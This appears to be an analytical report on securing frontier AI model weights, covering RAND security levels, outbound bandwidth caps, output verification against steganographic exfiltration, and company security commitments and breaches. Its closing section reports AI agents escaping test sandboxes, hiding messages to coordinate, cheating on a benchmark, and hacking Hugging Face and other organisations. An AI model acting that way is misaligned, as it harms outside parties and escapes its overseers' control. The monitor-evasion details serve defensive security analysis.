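OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a different test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then cut its training cluster off from the internet, and it now has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet from inside. It concluded that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone. This is a sensible way to test containment, because the attackers are the systems OpenAI wants to contain. The test is much weaker evidence about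 theft, since the models can't bribe a technician or walk out with a disk, and OpenAI runs the tests itself.

### The order of work

RAND's 2024 list of urgent priorities has eight items:

- a security plan that covers all the main threats to the weights
- centralising the copies
- reducing the number of people with access
- making the interfaces to the weights harder to abuse
- insider threat programmes
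- several layers of defence
- realistic attack tests by outsiders
- confidential computing, which RAND considers harder than the rest

Completely isolated networks are on a list of slower projects, separate from the list of urgent measures. Patching, hardware keys and logging are part of the SL1 and SL2 benchmarks but are on neither list, presumably because the urgent list contains only measures that AI companies had not yet fully implemented.

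RAND doesn't rank the eight items. The dependencies between individual controls are therefore mostly inferences from how the controls work.

| Control | What it needs first | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Moving copies to a few systems | An inventory of the copies | Inference |
| Access limits and monitoring for the weights | Copies in a few known places | RAND |
| Two-person approval | A separate, strong login for each person | Inference |
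| Logs that identify the right person | The same strong logins | Inference |
| Running only signed code | A review process and well-protected signing keys | Inference |
| Relying on an air gap | Mature controls from the lower levels | RAND's general advice to finish one level before the next |

The search for copies, the introduction of hardware keys, faster patching and the insider programme can happen at the same time, since they don't depend on one another and mostly involve different staff. The first outside test can also come early, since a good team may find copies that the company's own search missed. A company can design and build the isolated network while still working on the basics, as RAND advises for slow projects, but it shouldn't count on the air gap to protect the weights until the other controls work.

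The order is less strict for a new model. If a company trains the model behind an air gap from the first step, no older copies exist outside, and the inventory starts short. The company still has to control who can read the weights, which programs run next to them and what people carry out. Nevo similarly treats air-gapped access as one of several ways to control access, suited to work that needs the most freedom with highly sensitive material.

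### Would a determined state get in anyway?

A sceptic could say that these are ordinary corporate security measures, which a determined state will defeat anyway, and that the money would be better spent on the air gap. RAND's own findings partly support this. An attacker with 50 secret software flaws can get past monitoring software and modest layers of defence that might stop an attacker with two. In an earlier RAND study, the median time before an outsider found such a flaw was five years.

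States also use simple methods when they work. RAND cites a Google Cloud report that state hackers consistently exploit weak passwords, which account for nearly half of the security incidents on Google Cloud customers' accounts. The largest known theft of US federal data, from the Office of Personnel Management, probably began when someone tricked staff into giving up their logins. A company without basic security controls is also vulnerable to much weaker attackers. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, got into Microsoft and Nvidia with methods such as targeted fake messages and hijacked phone numbers.

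Once a company closes the easy routes, an attacker has to use a secret flaw, recruit an employee or break in. Each use of a secret flaw risks exposing it, and a state can't reuse an exposed flaw in other operations. This supports Thiergart's claim that companies can at least make attacks much more expensive. The added expense can matter even to a very rich attacker, because a full-strength operation competes with a government's other top priorities.

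The evidence is weaker for another argument in favor of basic controls, which is that they make costly attacks visible. An attacker who knows many undisclosed software flaws may be able to disable the monitoring software, and an employee recruited by an attacker may leave nothing unusual in the logs if they do only their normal job. Detection is more credible when the logs are on hardware that an intruder can't alter, which RAND requires only at SL4.

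Basic security controls won't stop a state's top-priority operation, and RAND doesn't claim they will. But a company can't skip them and rely on the air gap instead, because a state can also steal a forgotten copy of the model on a test server.

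## How much protection does a cap on outbound data give?

An outbound bandwidth limit, or egress limit, caps how much data can leave a network per unit of time, and it is the main step between a connected network and an air gap. The thief who found the forgotten copy on the test server needed about 70 minutes to take the half-terabyte file because the connection could carry a gigabit a second. At a megabit a second, the transfer would have taken 49 days. A limit protects a training cluster well because it has little to send, but does much less for a service that answers millions of customers, where a thief can hide stolen data in the ordinary traffic.

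Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre over the network, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes that way, whatever the method of attack. Most security controls are meant to keep intruders out, but a cap still works after an intruder has taken over the computers behind it. A cap suits model weights because they are so large, but it would be useless for protecting passwords or source code.

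### How long a theft takes

The time a thief needs is

time = file size ÷ permitted rate

Network speeds are in bits and a byte has 8 bits, so the 2.1 terabytes of Mistral Large 4 come to 16.8 trillion bits.

| Permitted rate | 2.1 terabytes (2 bytes per parameter) | 0.53 terabytes (4 bits per parameter) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 28 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 47 hours | 12 hours |
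| 1 megabit a second | 194 days | 49 days |

These times assume the thief continuously uses the full permitted rate. A thief who uses only a tenth of it to avoid attention needs ten times as long.

A long theft is only better for the company if someone is looking for it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use a simple model in which the company has the same chance *p* of discovering the theft each day. The chance that a theft lasting *T* days finishes unnoticed is then

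(1 − p)ᵀ

If *p* is 1%, a thief who needs 47 hours succeeds about 98% of the time, and one who needs 194 days succeeds about 14% of the time. If nobody monitors the traffic, *p* is close to zero and the thief will almost certainly succeed eventually. The delay still helps, because a model stolen over two years may be obsolete by the time the last piece arrives.

### Smaller files weaken the cap

Brown and colleagues estimate that a thief could shrink the weights 16-fold to 100-fold with little loss of quality, well beyond the four-bit version in the table. Companies need their compressed models to run efficiently, but a thief can accept a file that needs a lot of repair before it is usable. At 1 megabit a second, the 194 days in the table would fall to 12 days at 16-fold compression and 2 days at 100-fold.

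The main experiments used models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 4 is at least 150 times larger. The 16-fold result comes from the smaller model. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress better, but stealing and restoring a large model would be stronger evidence. A cautious company should still set its cap for the smallest file a thief might find useful. For a copy of Large 4 compressed 100-fold to take 194 days to send, the cap would have to be 10 kilobits a second. That is about 300 tokens of plain text a second (a token is a word or part of a word), enough for a few conversations at once.

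Brown and colleagues also tested defences that make weights harder to compress or harder for a thief to reassemble. They consider a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that survives the theft, the most attractive defence because it is cheap and fairly robust. A watermark helps a company prove where a stolen model came from, but it does not prevent the theft.

### Which clusters can bear a low cap

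Suppose a company sells access to a model the size of Large 4 and sends its customers a million tokens of text a second, at 4 bytes each. That is 4 megabytes (32 megabits) a second, or about 350 gigabytes a day. In about six days, the company sends out as much data as the 2.1-terabyte weights file contains. A cap below 32 megabits a second would cut off customers, and in practice the cap has to be higher to leave room for busy hours. Images, audio and video would add far more data.

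A thief couldn't use all of this capacity, because customers would notice that their answers were missing. With 1% of it, stealing the full file would take about 20 months, and stealing a copy compressed 16-fold would take a little over five weeks. So the cap still gives a public service some protection, but the company has to be able to spot a small amount of stolen data within a large legitimate flow.

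A low cap is much less of a problem for the training cluster, since a megabit a second allows almost 11 gigabytes of logs and progress figures a day. Internal research can also work under a low cap if the researchers' tools and the data they produce stay on the same side of the capped connection. Training spread over several sites is harder, because the sites normally exchange updates about as large as the model itself. The draft SL5 standard requires anything too big for the limit to travel on encrypted physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make multi-site training infeasible.

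A low cap is therefore most useful for models that a company hasn't released.

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 Redwood Research post, makes a more optimistic case for public services. It argues that a company's best model probably won't output vastly more data over its lifetime than is in its weights, because if customers used the model that much, the company would do better to spend more on training and sell a stronger one. The post estimates that the output would exceed the weights by at most a few orders of magnitude, and that the two might even be similar in size once the output is compressed. The company could then limit the total amount of data that ever leaves, so that a thief would reach the limit before getting the whole model.

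At a million tokens a second, the service in the example produces about 60 times the size of its weights in a year. This is within the range Redwood Research expected, but far too much for a limit on the total to work unless the output is heavily compressed. The post's author, who isn't a security expert, gave about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. According to the post, the method suits cheaper mass-market models less well because they produce far more text for their size.

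### Making the legitimate output smaller

A company can work within a lower cap by sending out less data. Redwood Research points out that customers' prompts never need to be sent back out, and that a model that writes several drafts can send only the best one. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning, combining results before sending them, or sending out only a plan for an experiment, for less capable models outside to carry out.

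Text also compresses well. If the same small model runs on both sides of the boundary, it can predict most of what the large model will write, and the sender transmits only the corrections. On real chatbot conversations, Rinberg and colleagues reduced text to 18% of its original size with an ordinary small model, and to 10% with versions tuned to particular subjects. They count an uncompressed token as roughly 15 to 17 bits, so 10% is about 1.6 bits per token. At that rate, the service in the example would need 1.6 megabits a second instead of 32, and stealing the weights would take about four months instead of six days. In 2024, Redwood Research hoped for 0.1 bits per token.

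This compression takes extra computing, and it only works if both copies of the small model produce exactly the same predictions. Rounding differences between machines often prevent this, and one mismatch can garble the rest of an answer.

Rinberg and colleagues also tried a much more extreme method, in which a small model outside the boundary attempts a problem and asks ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, and the strong model inside sends back ten bits. Of the problems that only stronger models had solved at first, the small model solved 23% to 72% on the easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on the harder ones with this help. But on several tests it did almost as well when it answered its own questions. It solved 19% of the school mathematics problems alone and 23% with help, and 36% and 38% of the short programming tasks. The strong model could also see the correct answers in these tests,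 which it wouldn't have in real use. The results are therefore weak evidence that ten bits can replace a full answer from the strong model, but they suggest that a company could put its strongest model behind a very tight cap and let a weaker one write the text.

### Software limits and hardware limits

A company can set a cap in its router or firewall software within an afternoon. It can choose different limits for different destinations, raise them when traffic grows, and get an alert when a machine sends more than usual. But an attacker who takes over the router, the firewall or an administrator's account can raise the limits too.

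A hardware limit is a physical property of the equipment, such as a link that can't carry data above a certain rate. The draft SL5 standard requires one around its weight enclaves, the inner zones for systems with direct access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want the limit to hold even if every other protection fails and nobody notices the theft. They don't prescribe a rate, because it depends on the size of the model and on how long the company wants a theft to take. They also say that the method assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and that a company needs other controls if they aren't.

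Redwood Research's design for a data centre adds several independent devices, preferably from different manufacturers, to count the outgoing data, so that a hidden flaw in one doesn't disable them all. A device that only counts bits can be very simple, which makes it easier to check than most of the controls at SL4 and SL5.

The limit has to apply to the total traffic leaving the boundary, including management connections. If 10,000 servers may each send a megabit a second, together they can send 10 gigabits a second, enough to transfer the weights out in 28 minutes.

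Hardware limits are secure because they can't be raised on demand, but this also makes them inconvenient. Engineers who urgently need to move a large file can't raise the limit for an hour, so they have to carry a disk across or wait. It is probably sensible to combine a fixed hardware limit with a lower software limit. The software can then set off an alarm well before unusual traffic reaches the maximum, and the hardware limit still applies if an attacker disables the software.

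Neither kind of limit stops an intruder from using the model where it already runs. Redwood Research considers this less bad than losing the weights, since the company can end the abuse once it finds out. But an intruder who wants the model's help with a particular task may not need a copy of the weights.

### Anthropic's outbound controls

Anthropic introduced limits on data leaving the environments that hold model weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. If outbound traffic is unusually high, security systems can block it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits as "preliminary" and more experimental than most of its other new controls, which follow established practice elsewhere.

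Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that even a thief who had deeply compromised its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. This was a prediction, so the 2025 controls evidently didn't achieve it yet. Anthropic reported that introducing the limits did immediately improve its ability to detect intruders, because its staff had to find out what data was leaving and why. Any company that tries to cap its traffic is likely to benefit in the same way, and it would need the same knowledge to build an air gap.

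Anthropic says in the report that it may eventually have to restrict weights and other key assets to air-gapped networks, and that the bandwidth controls help it prepare for this. The ASL-3 security standard does not cover state attackers who specifically target the company, so the 2025 controls were a defence against criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic said it would keep improving both the outbound controls and its protection against more sophisticated insiders.

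Since then, Anthropic employees have co-written several papers on making such limits more effective, including the 2026 work on compressing outputs and two studies of how to check them.

### Checking that the outputs are genuine

For a public service, the remaining problem is that a compromised server could hide pieces of the weights in normal-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes catching this by repeating the server's work. A language model picks each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called the seed, so a second computer with the same model, prompt and seed should choose the same tokens.

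In this design, the company logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server reruns a random sample and compares the results, and the security team investigates suspicious differences. Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another. The checking server doesn't have to respond to customers, so the company can isolate it, even behind an air gap.

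Even honest servers don't match perfectly, because chips add up long lists of numbers in varying orders and the small rounding differences occasionally change which token is chosen. The detector therefore has to allow mismatches that could plausibly be accidents, and a thief can in principle use any mismatch it allows.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on public models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, they calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the output's information capacity, which would make a theft at least 200 times slower. For the service in the example, the theft would take more than three years instead of six days.

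The paper's abstract puts the false alarm rate below 1%, but the main text gives 0.01%. If the rate applies to each token, as the design suggests, a company that checked a million tokens a second would get up to 10,000 false alarms a second at the first rate and about 100 at the second. Both are far too many for people to review, so the company needs a rule for combining the evidence, which the paper deliberately leaves unspecified.

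*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) provides such a rule. Its monitor first measures how often each kind of mismatch occurs in honest answers, using trusted traffic. It then keeps a running score, which rises when an answer contains more suspicious mismatches than expected and falls when it doesn't. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1% over the monitor's entire run, however long, provided the prompts and server software stay similar to those it was calibrated on. Both change regularly on a public service, so the monitor would have to be recalibrated often.

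Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues simulated 1,000 streams of 250 answers for each of four models. When the attacker didn't know the seeds, the monitor caught every stream, typically after 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms. In the same test, the 2025 detector raised an alarm on every honest stream and missed every attack. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier work, because the researchers had to choose its alarm rule themselves, but it does show that a detector with a good theoretical bound can still lack a usable alarm.

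Attackers who know the seeds are harder to catch. The new monitor caught only some of them, depending on the model and how fast the data leaked. On Qwen3-30B-A3B it caught none within 250 answers, even at the highest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token. This is consistent with the 2025 result, since 0.03 bits is only about 0.2% of a token's capacity. At a million tokens a second, a thief who leaked that much in every answer would need almost 18 years to leak the 2.1-terabyte file, or a little over a year with 16-fold compression.

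All of this depends on the company keeping the attacker out of the checking server and the logs, and on no data leaving by other routes, such as the timing of messages. A rate of 0.03 bits per token is also slow only for large files. A 256-bit encryption key could leave in fewer than 10,000 tokens, which is a few long answers. A thief who already had a disk with the encrypted weights might need only that key.

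## Which security levels have AI companies reached?

The leading AI companies are probably at about SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and single insiders. Most outsiders who have published an estimate think so, but none had an independent audit to draw on, and no such audit appears to be public. The companies' own documents are of limited help because they mostly describe what a company will do once its models become more capable, and because Anthropic and Google use their own security standards alongside RAND's.

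### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic runs its most capable models under ASL-3, which combines security for the weights with safeguards against misuse. Anthropic introduced the standard in May 2025 and said its security measures were meant to protect against non-state attackers. Besides the outbound limits, the company listed rules for changing its systems, control over the software on employees' computers, and a requirement that two people authorise certain actions.

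Anthropic's list of planned controls from October 2024 is more specific. The company wanted to end permanent access to the weights. An employee who needed them would have to give a reason, confirm the request with a hardware key and get approval, and would then receive only temporary access with the fewest possible permissions. For other work, researchers would use tools that never expose the weights. Employees' computers would run only approved software and would lose access if they fell behind on critical updates. Anthropic also planned to use fake weights files to catch intruders and to search its premises regularly for surveillance devices. The list was non-binding, but Anthropic said many of the measures were already in place.

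Most of these controls resemble RAND's benchmarks for SL3 and below, though RAND doesn't require a strict list of permitted programs until SL4. However, ASL-3 is weaker than SL3 against insiders. In May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic decided that the standard didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Until then, the standard had excluded only insiders who were both sophisticated and compromised by a state.

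The change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, gives the reasoning. The biological weapons scenarios behind ASL-3 involve large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thinks this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets around the safeguards, than through theft of the model's weights. It also argues that only a small number of employees could steal the weights. In its scenarios about automated AI research, the danger is sabotage by the model, which doesn't require theft.

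This argument holds fairly well if the thief keeps the weights secret. But an employee who posted them online would give everyone a model without safeguards, and Anthropic couldn't fix that the way it can fix a jailbreak.

### From a commitment to a recommendation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless security and safety measures kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its protections while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

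RAND's SL4 appears only in the recommendations, which call for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models with either of two capabilities. One is the ability to replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. The other is the ability to automate AI research, which Anthropic defines as being able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or plausibly doubling the pace of AI progress.

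Anthropic recommends SL4 to the industry, but its own commitments for the same capability are closer to SL3. If its models cross the weapons threshold, it will apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. For automated research, it plans ambitious security research projects and comprehensive, AI-monitored logs of its development work, but it doesn't promise a particular RAND level.

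Anthropic has also made three limited commitments that depend on its competitors, any of which could push it towards SL4. First, if it has or is about to have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. This obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, it will match competitors' protections or delay development, but only if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong protections. Third, if a single competitor introduces a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay development.

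The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version contains almost no meaningful commitments about when to release a model, and that Anthropic itself decides whether its arguments are good enough. This criticism also largely applies to security. A company can satisfy a requirement to make "a strong argument" in many ways, and Anthropic no longer publishes a list of controls for the next level up. It considers such lists too rigid for future protections, though it still uses the term ASL for its existing ones. But a promise that a company would drop under competitive pressure doesn't protect the weights either, and Anthropic now says openly which measures it won't take alone.

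In May 2026, the weapons threshold changed from covering models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers to covering those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models may significantly help such attackers but don't meet the new threshold. The SL4 recommendation might already have applied under the old wording.

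### Anthropic's timetable

Anthropic publishes its security targets in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and stresses in its policy that they are public goals, not hard commitments. The main target is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027, to protect both the model weights and the training process. In October 2026 it added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms, which matter more as it builds its own data centres. The public version leaves out some details, and Anthropic doesn't say that finishing the list would bring it to SL4.

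Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, several months before the July target. It expects to have met most of its other goals by then, but it doesn't name the general security upgrade among them. The capability for which it recommends SL4 could therefore arrive before the basic work is finished.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* records a February 2026 plan for a small mock research environment with isolated networks, a few restricted remote connections and matching physical security. In May, after initial discussions, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, though it had put little effort into physical security. It had also begun adding some of the necessary controls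 to its working systems, and planned to run inference in isolated environments in the near future.

That is preparation for the higher levels, but a company can prototype an isolated network while its main systems stay at SL3.

### Google's level 2+

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) ties protections to capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. For misuse risks, the April 2026 update raised the standard to what Google calls Security Level 2+. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis that shares the framework's name, describes this as RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

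So Google is trying to stop roughly the attackers that SL3 is designed for. But it calls the result 2+ rather than 3, which suggests it doesn't promise everything in RAND's SL3 benchmark.

| Standard | Non-state groups | Insiders | States that target the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND SL3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic ASL-3 | Yes | Only less sophisticated ones who aren't working for a state | No |
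| Google 2+ | Yes | Yes | Not among the stated additions |

The table compares aims, so it doesn't show that Google's weights are safer from insiders than Anthropic's. Google's security may also be better than its minimum. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies security measures before a model reaches a critical capability level, as part of normal development. The outside analysis supports the higher standard but criticises the framework for relying on Google's own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

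### OpenAI and its unreleased models

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis written after a series of security lapses at Anthropic in spring 2026, quotes a provision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It covers models that have reached "Critical" capability in one of the areas OpenAI tracks, or that OpenAI expects to reach it. These models need additional safety and security controls during development, even if OpenAI never releases them. This rule is sensible because a model can be stolen before its release.

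The analysis points out two gaps. OpenAI might never test a variant it built only for internal research, and would then not know whether the variant is at Critical. An internal model can also be more dangerous than the public one without being at Critical, for instance because researchers removed its safeguards or trained it to deceive so they could study deception. The published framework is also vague about what the extra security would be and when it would be in place.

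*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that companies protect such internal models better than their public ones, and at least well enough to stop an OC4 attacker. Anthropic, for example, has an unreleased system it calls Model 2, which The Next Web describes as somewhat more capable than Anthropic's strongest released model. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 may be specialised for internal work or too dangerous to release. Either way, a model without customers is much easier to air-gap.

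In 2025, OpenAI moved sensitive technology to isolated systems and began to deny outbound connections by default, the Financial Times reported. This policy still allows approved connections, so it isn't an air gap. It also can't have closed every route, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over the internet in July 2026. OpenAI cut off its training cluster only after that attack, which suggests the cluster hadn't been isolated before.

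### Meta and xAI

Less evidence is available for Meta and xAI. *METR's Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of many AI companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that 11 of them include provisions on securing model weights. Meta and xAI are among the nine companies whose policies define capability thresholds, and xAI relies more than most on benchmark scores to decide how dangerous a model is.

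Outsiders can often reproduce a benchmark score. But the score measures the model, so a company can use it to decide when to improve its security but not to judge how good that security is. Meta has also published the weights of many of its models. Theft is no longer a concern for those, so Meta's security level matters only for the models it keeps closed. METR's comparison doesn't provide enough evidence to place either company on RAND's scale.

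### What the outside estimates rest on

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. She thought a few advanced ones might have begun on some SL4 measures, while others were much further behind. This was her own estimate, since she said no company states its level publicly. She co-led an industry-wide task force of about 40 people, so she was better placed than most to judge, but she didn't name companies or explain how she had assessed them.

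A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at about SL3. It gives RAND's definition of that level but no assessment to support this estimate. Its most concrete evidence comes from Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which describes two controls that go some way towards SL4. One allows only approved programs to run. The other is the outbound limit, which Anthropic enforces in the network, whereas RAND's SL4 requires it in hardware.

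The Financial Times report from December 2026, which placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, relied on two unnamed people.

The three estimates are consistent, since companies that were finishing SL2 in early 2025 could well have reached SL3 by late 2026. But relatively few people know these companies' security in detail, and they tend to know one another, so the estimates may partly repeat the same opinion. The estimates are also too rough to show whether one company is ahead of another.

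A company's security can also be more uneven than a single number shows. A company with a few SL4 controls that still lacks something from SL3 is at SL2. A security commentary on Anthropic's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic's offline monitoring, which checks activity after the event, still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. Anthropic may have other monitoring in those places, so this doesn't settle its level. But RAND expects automatic alerts at SL3 for unusual behaviour around the weights, and a company can't be confident of noticing a theft on machines it monitors only in part.

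### Known breaches

In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart also mentioned a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design. These cases show that both outsiders and employees have taken valuable technical information from leading companies, though neither case involved model weights.

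Anthropic accidentally exposed internal information twice in March 2026, with no attacker involved. First, its content management system, which made files public by default, exposed files about Mythos Preview, then an unannounced model. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that the files included a draft blog post and internal benchmark results, and that the leak forced Anthropic to confirm the model's existence earlier than planned. Later that month, Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The first mistake is weak evidence of Anthropic's RAND level, because a website system probably has little to do with how the company stores model weights. The second is more worrying, because an attacker can search leaked code for flaws.

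The most serious reported case is from April 2026. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in critical software. On the same day, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group used a third-party contractor's access to reach the model.

The Next Web describes what may be the same incident, based on Anthropic's August report. Some contractors at companies that label training data exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. They used it to run models outside their assigned work. This access was available for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes and shut off the access the same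 day. It reported that nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks.

The intruders used the model without authorisation but didn't steal it, so Anthropic could end their access as soon as it knew. The incident still counts against Anthropic's security, because intruders got past its controls on a highly sensitive model and the company didn't discover this itself. An air gap around the training cluster wouldn't have helped, since the contractors used a connection meant to let people outside the company work with the models.

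Restricting who may use a model also does little to secure its weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains that the company's public Fable 5 and invitation-only Mythos 5 have identical weights but different filters. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights from a data centre that serves the public would therefore have Mythos 5 as well.

Nobody has confirmed a theft of weights in any of these cases. The International AI Safety Report 2026 reported no confirmed theft as of December 2025, and the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026 don't include one. But this is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a thief would copy the file and leave the original in place, and a state that succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet.

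### What an outsider can verify

Outsiders can compare successive versions of a policy, check whether a company meets its published deadlines and count the incidents it discloses. They can't see how many copies of the weights exist, who can read them or whether the outbound limits work. Companies have good reason to withhold much of this. Anthropic says it redacts its roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections.

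Honest disclosure also has limits, because a company can only report the problems it knows about. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons didn't run on its platforms for human feedback, which about 50,000 people could use. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of suspicious requests. The Next Web reports that Anthropic missed this in its February 2026 Risk Report because it hadn't considered those platforms a source of risk. Anthropic later lowered its assessment of its safety for that period and concluded that other, similar problems were now more likely. These were safeguards against misuse, but a company could overlook a copy of the weights in the same way.

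Anthropic's policy provides for some outside checks, but none of them tests weight security. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its own main procedures, not whether the protections work. An external review of a Risk Report is required only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and has significant redactions. The reviewers must be experts in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities, but they don't need experience in breaking into networks. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can also request a review, but it had not requested one for the August report when The Next Web wrote about it.

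METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage. Anthropic gave METR evidence that isn't public, including a fuller version of the report. This is more than most outsiders get, but METR was assessing an argument about sabotage and did not try to steal the model's weights.

For the August 2026 report, Anthropic also had its model Mythos 5 compare a draft with the company's internal messages, documents and code. The 24-minute review described the section the model read as largely faithful to the record. It also criticized part of the text as too reassuring, and said Anthropic had completely removed an incident it could have described in general terms. Anthropic published these criticisms, but a company's own model isn't an independent auditor, and nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison.

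An audit against RAND's levels wouldn't have to reveal anything useful to an attacker. The auditor could publish the level it tested, the scope of the test and the result, and keep the details confidential. RAND already asks companies at SL3 to be tested by an elite outside team, so a company that has reached that level should already have most of the evidence.

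## What did OpenAI and Anthropic disconnect from the internet in 2026?

OpenAI removed live internet access while training its frontier models and during most of its tests of them, and Anthropic restricted it across its internal evaluations. Both companies acted after their models had broken into or misused other organisations' computers, so the aim was to contain the models rather than protect them from theft. Neither change is an air gap. OpenAI's models can no longer browse the live web during training, but the systems around them keep some automated connections to the outside. OpenAI's own agents found flaws in almost all of these connections when the company tested them.

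### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI switched off internet access in the sandboxes for some training and test tasks. The models still needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let the sandboxes contact a package service on its internal network, which could download packages from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents exploited flaws in this service to reach the rest of the internet. They also used the service to leave messages for one another, so agents that were supposed to work alone could share what they had found.

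An internal team noticed some of this in late May, while OpenAI was training several research models it didn't plan to release. But the people who handled a package service outage in early July didn't realise how much the messages mattered. They closed one known route, rebuilt the service and let cybersecurity tests resume, but by 8 July agents had found another way out.

In ExploitGym, the test behind the attack, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents that were stuck searched the internet for answers, which led some of them to Hugging Face. They used login details already exposed online and previously unknown software flaws to run programs on dozens of its servers and obtain a limited amount of private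 data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also hacked four other services, which remain unnamed.

Most of the agents had already got the right code by cheating. They continued because they had read that the test also checks how a model found its answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Nobody could have predicted an intrusion at Hugging Face from the wording of the task, which is a good reason to restrict what a model can reach as well as what it is asked to do.

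OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, 54 days after an agent first reached the internet without permission and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. By then, agents also had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

In its research clusters, OpenAI first stopped frontier-model runs that could execute code or use online tools, then allowed them back case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The old package service did not meet the new design rule in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which requires that breaking into a single program or supporting service not be enough to reach the internet.

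### Anthropic's three disclosures

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces the breaches to misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident on 9 September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

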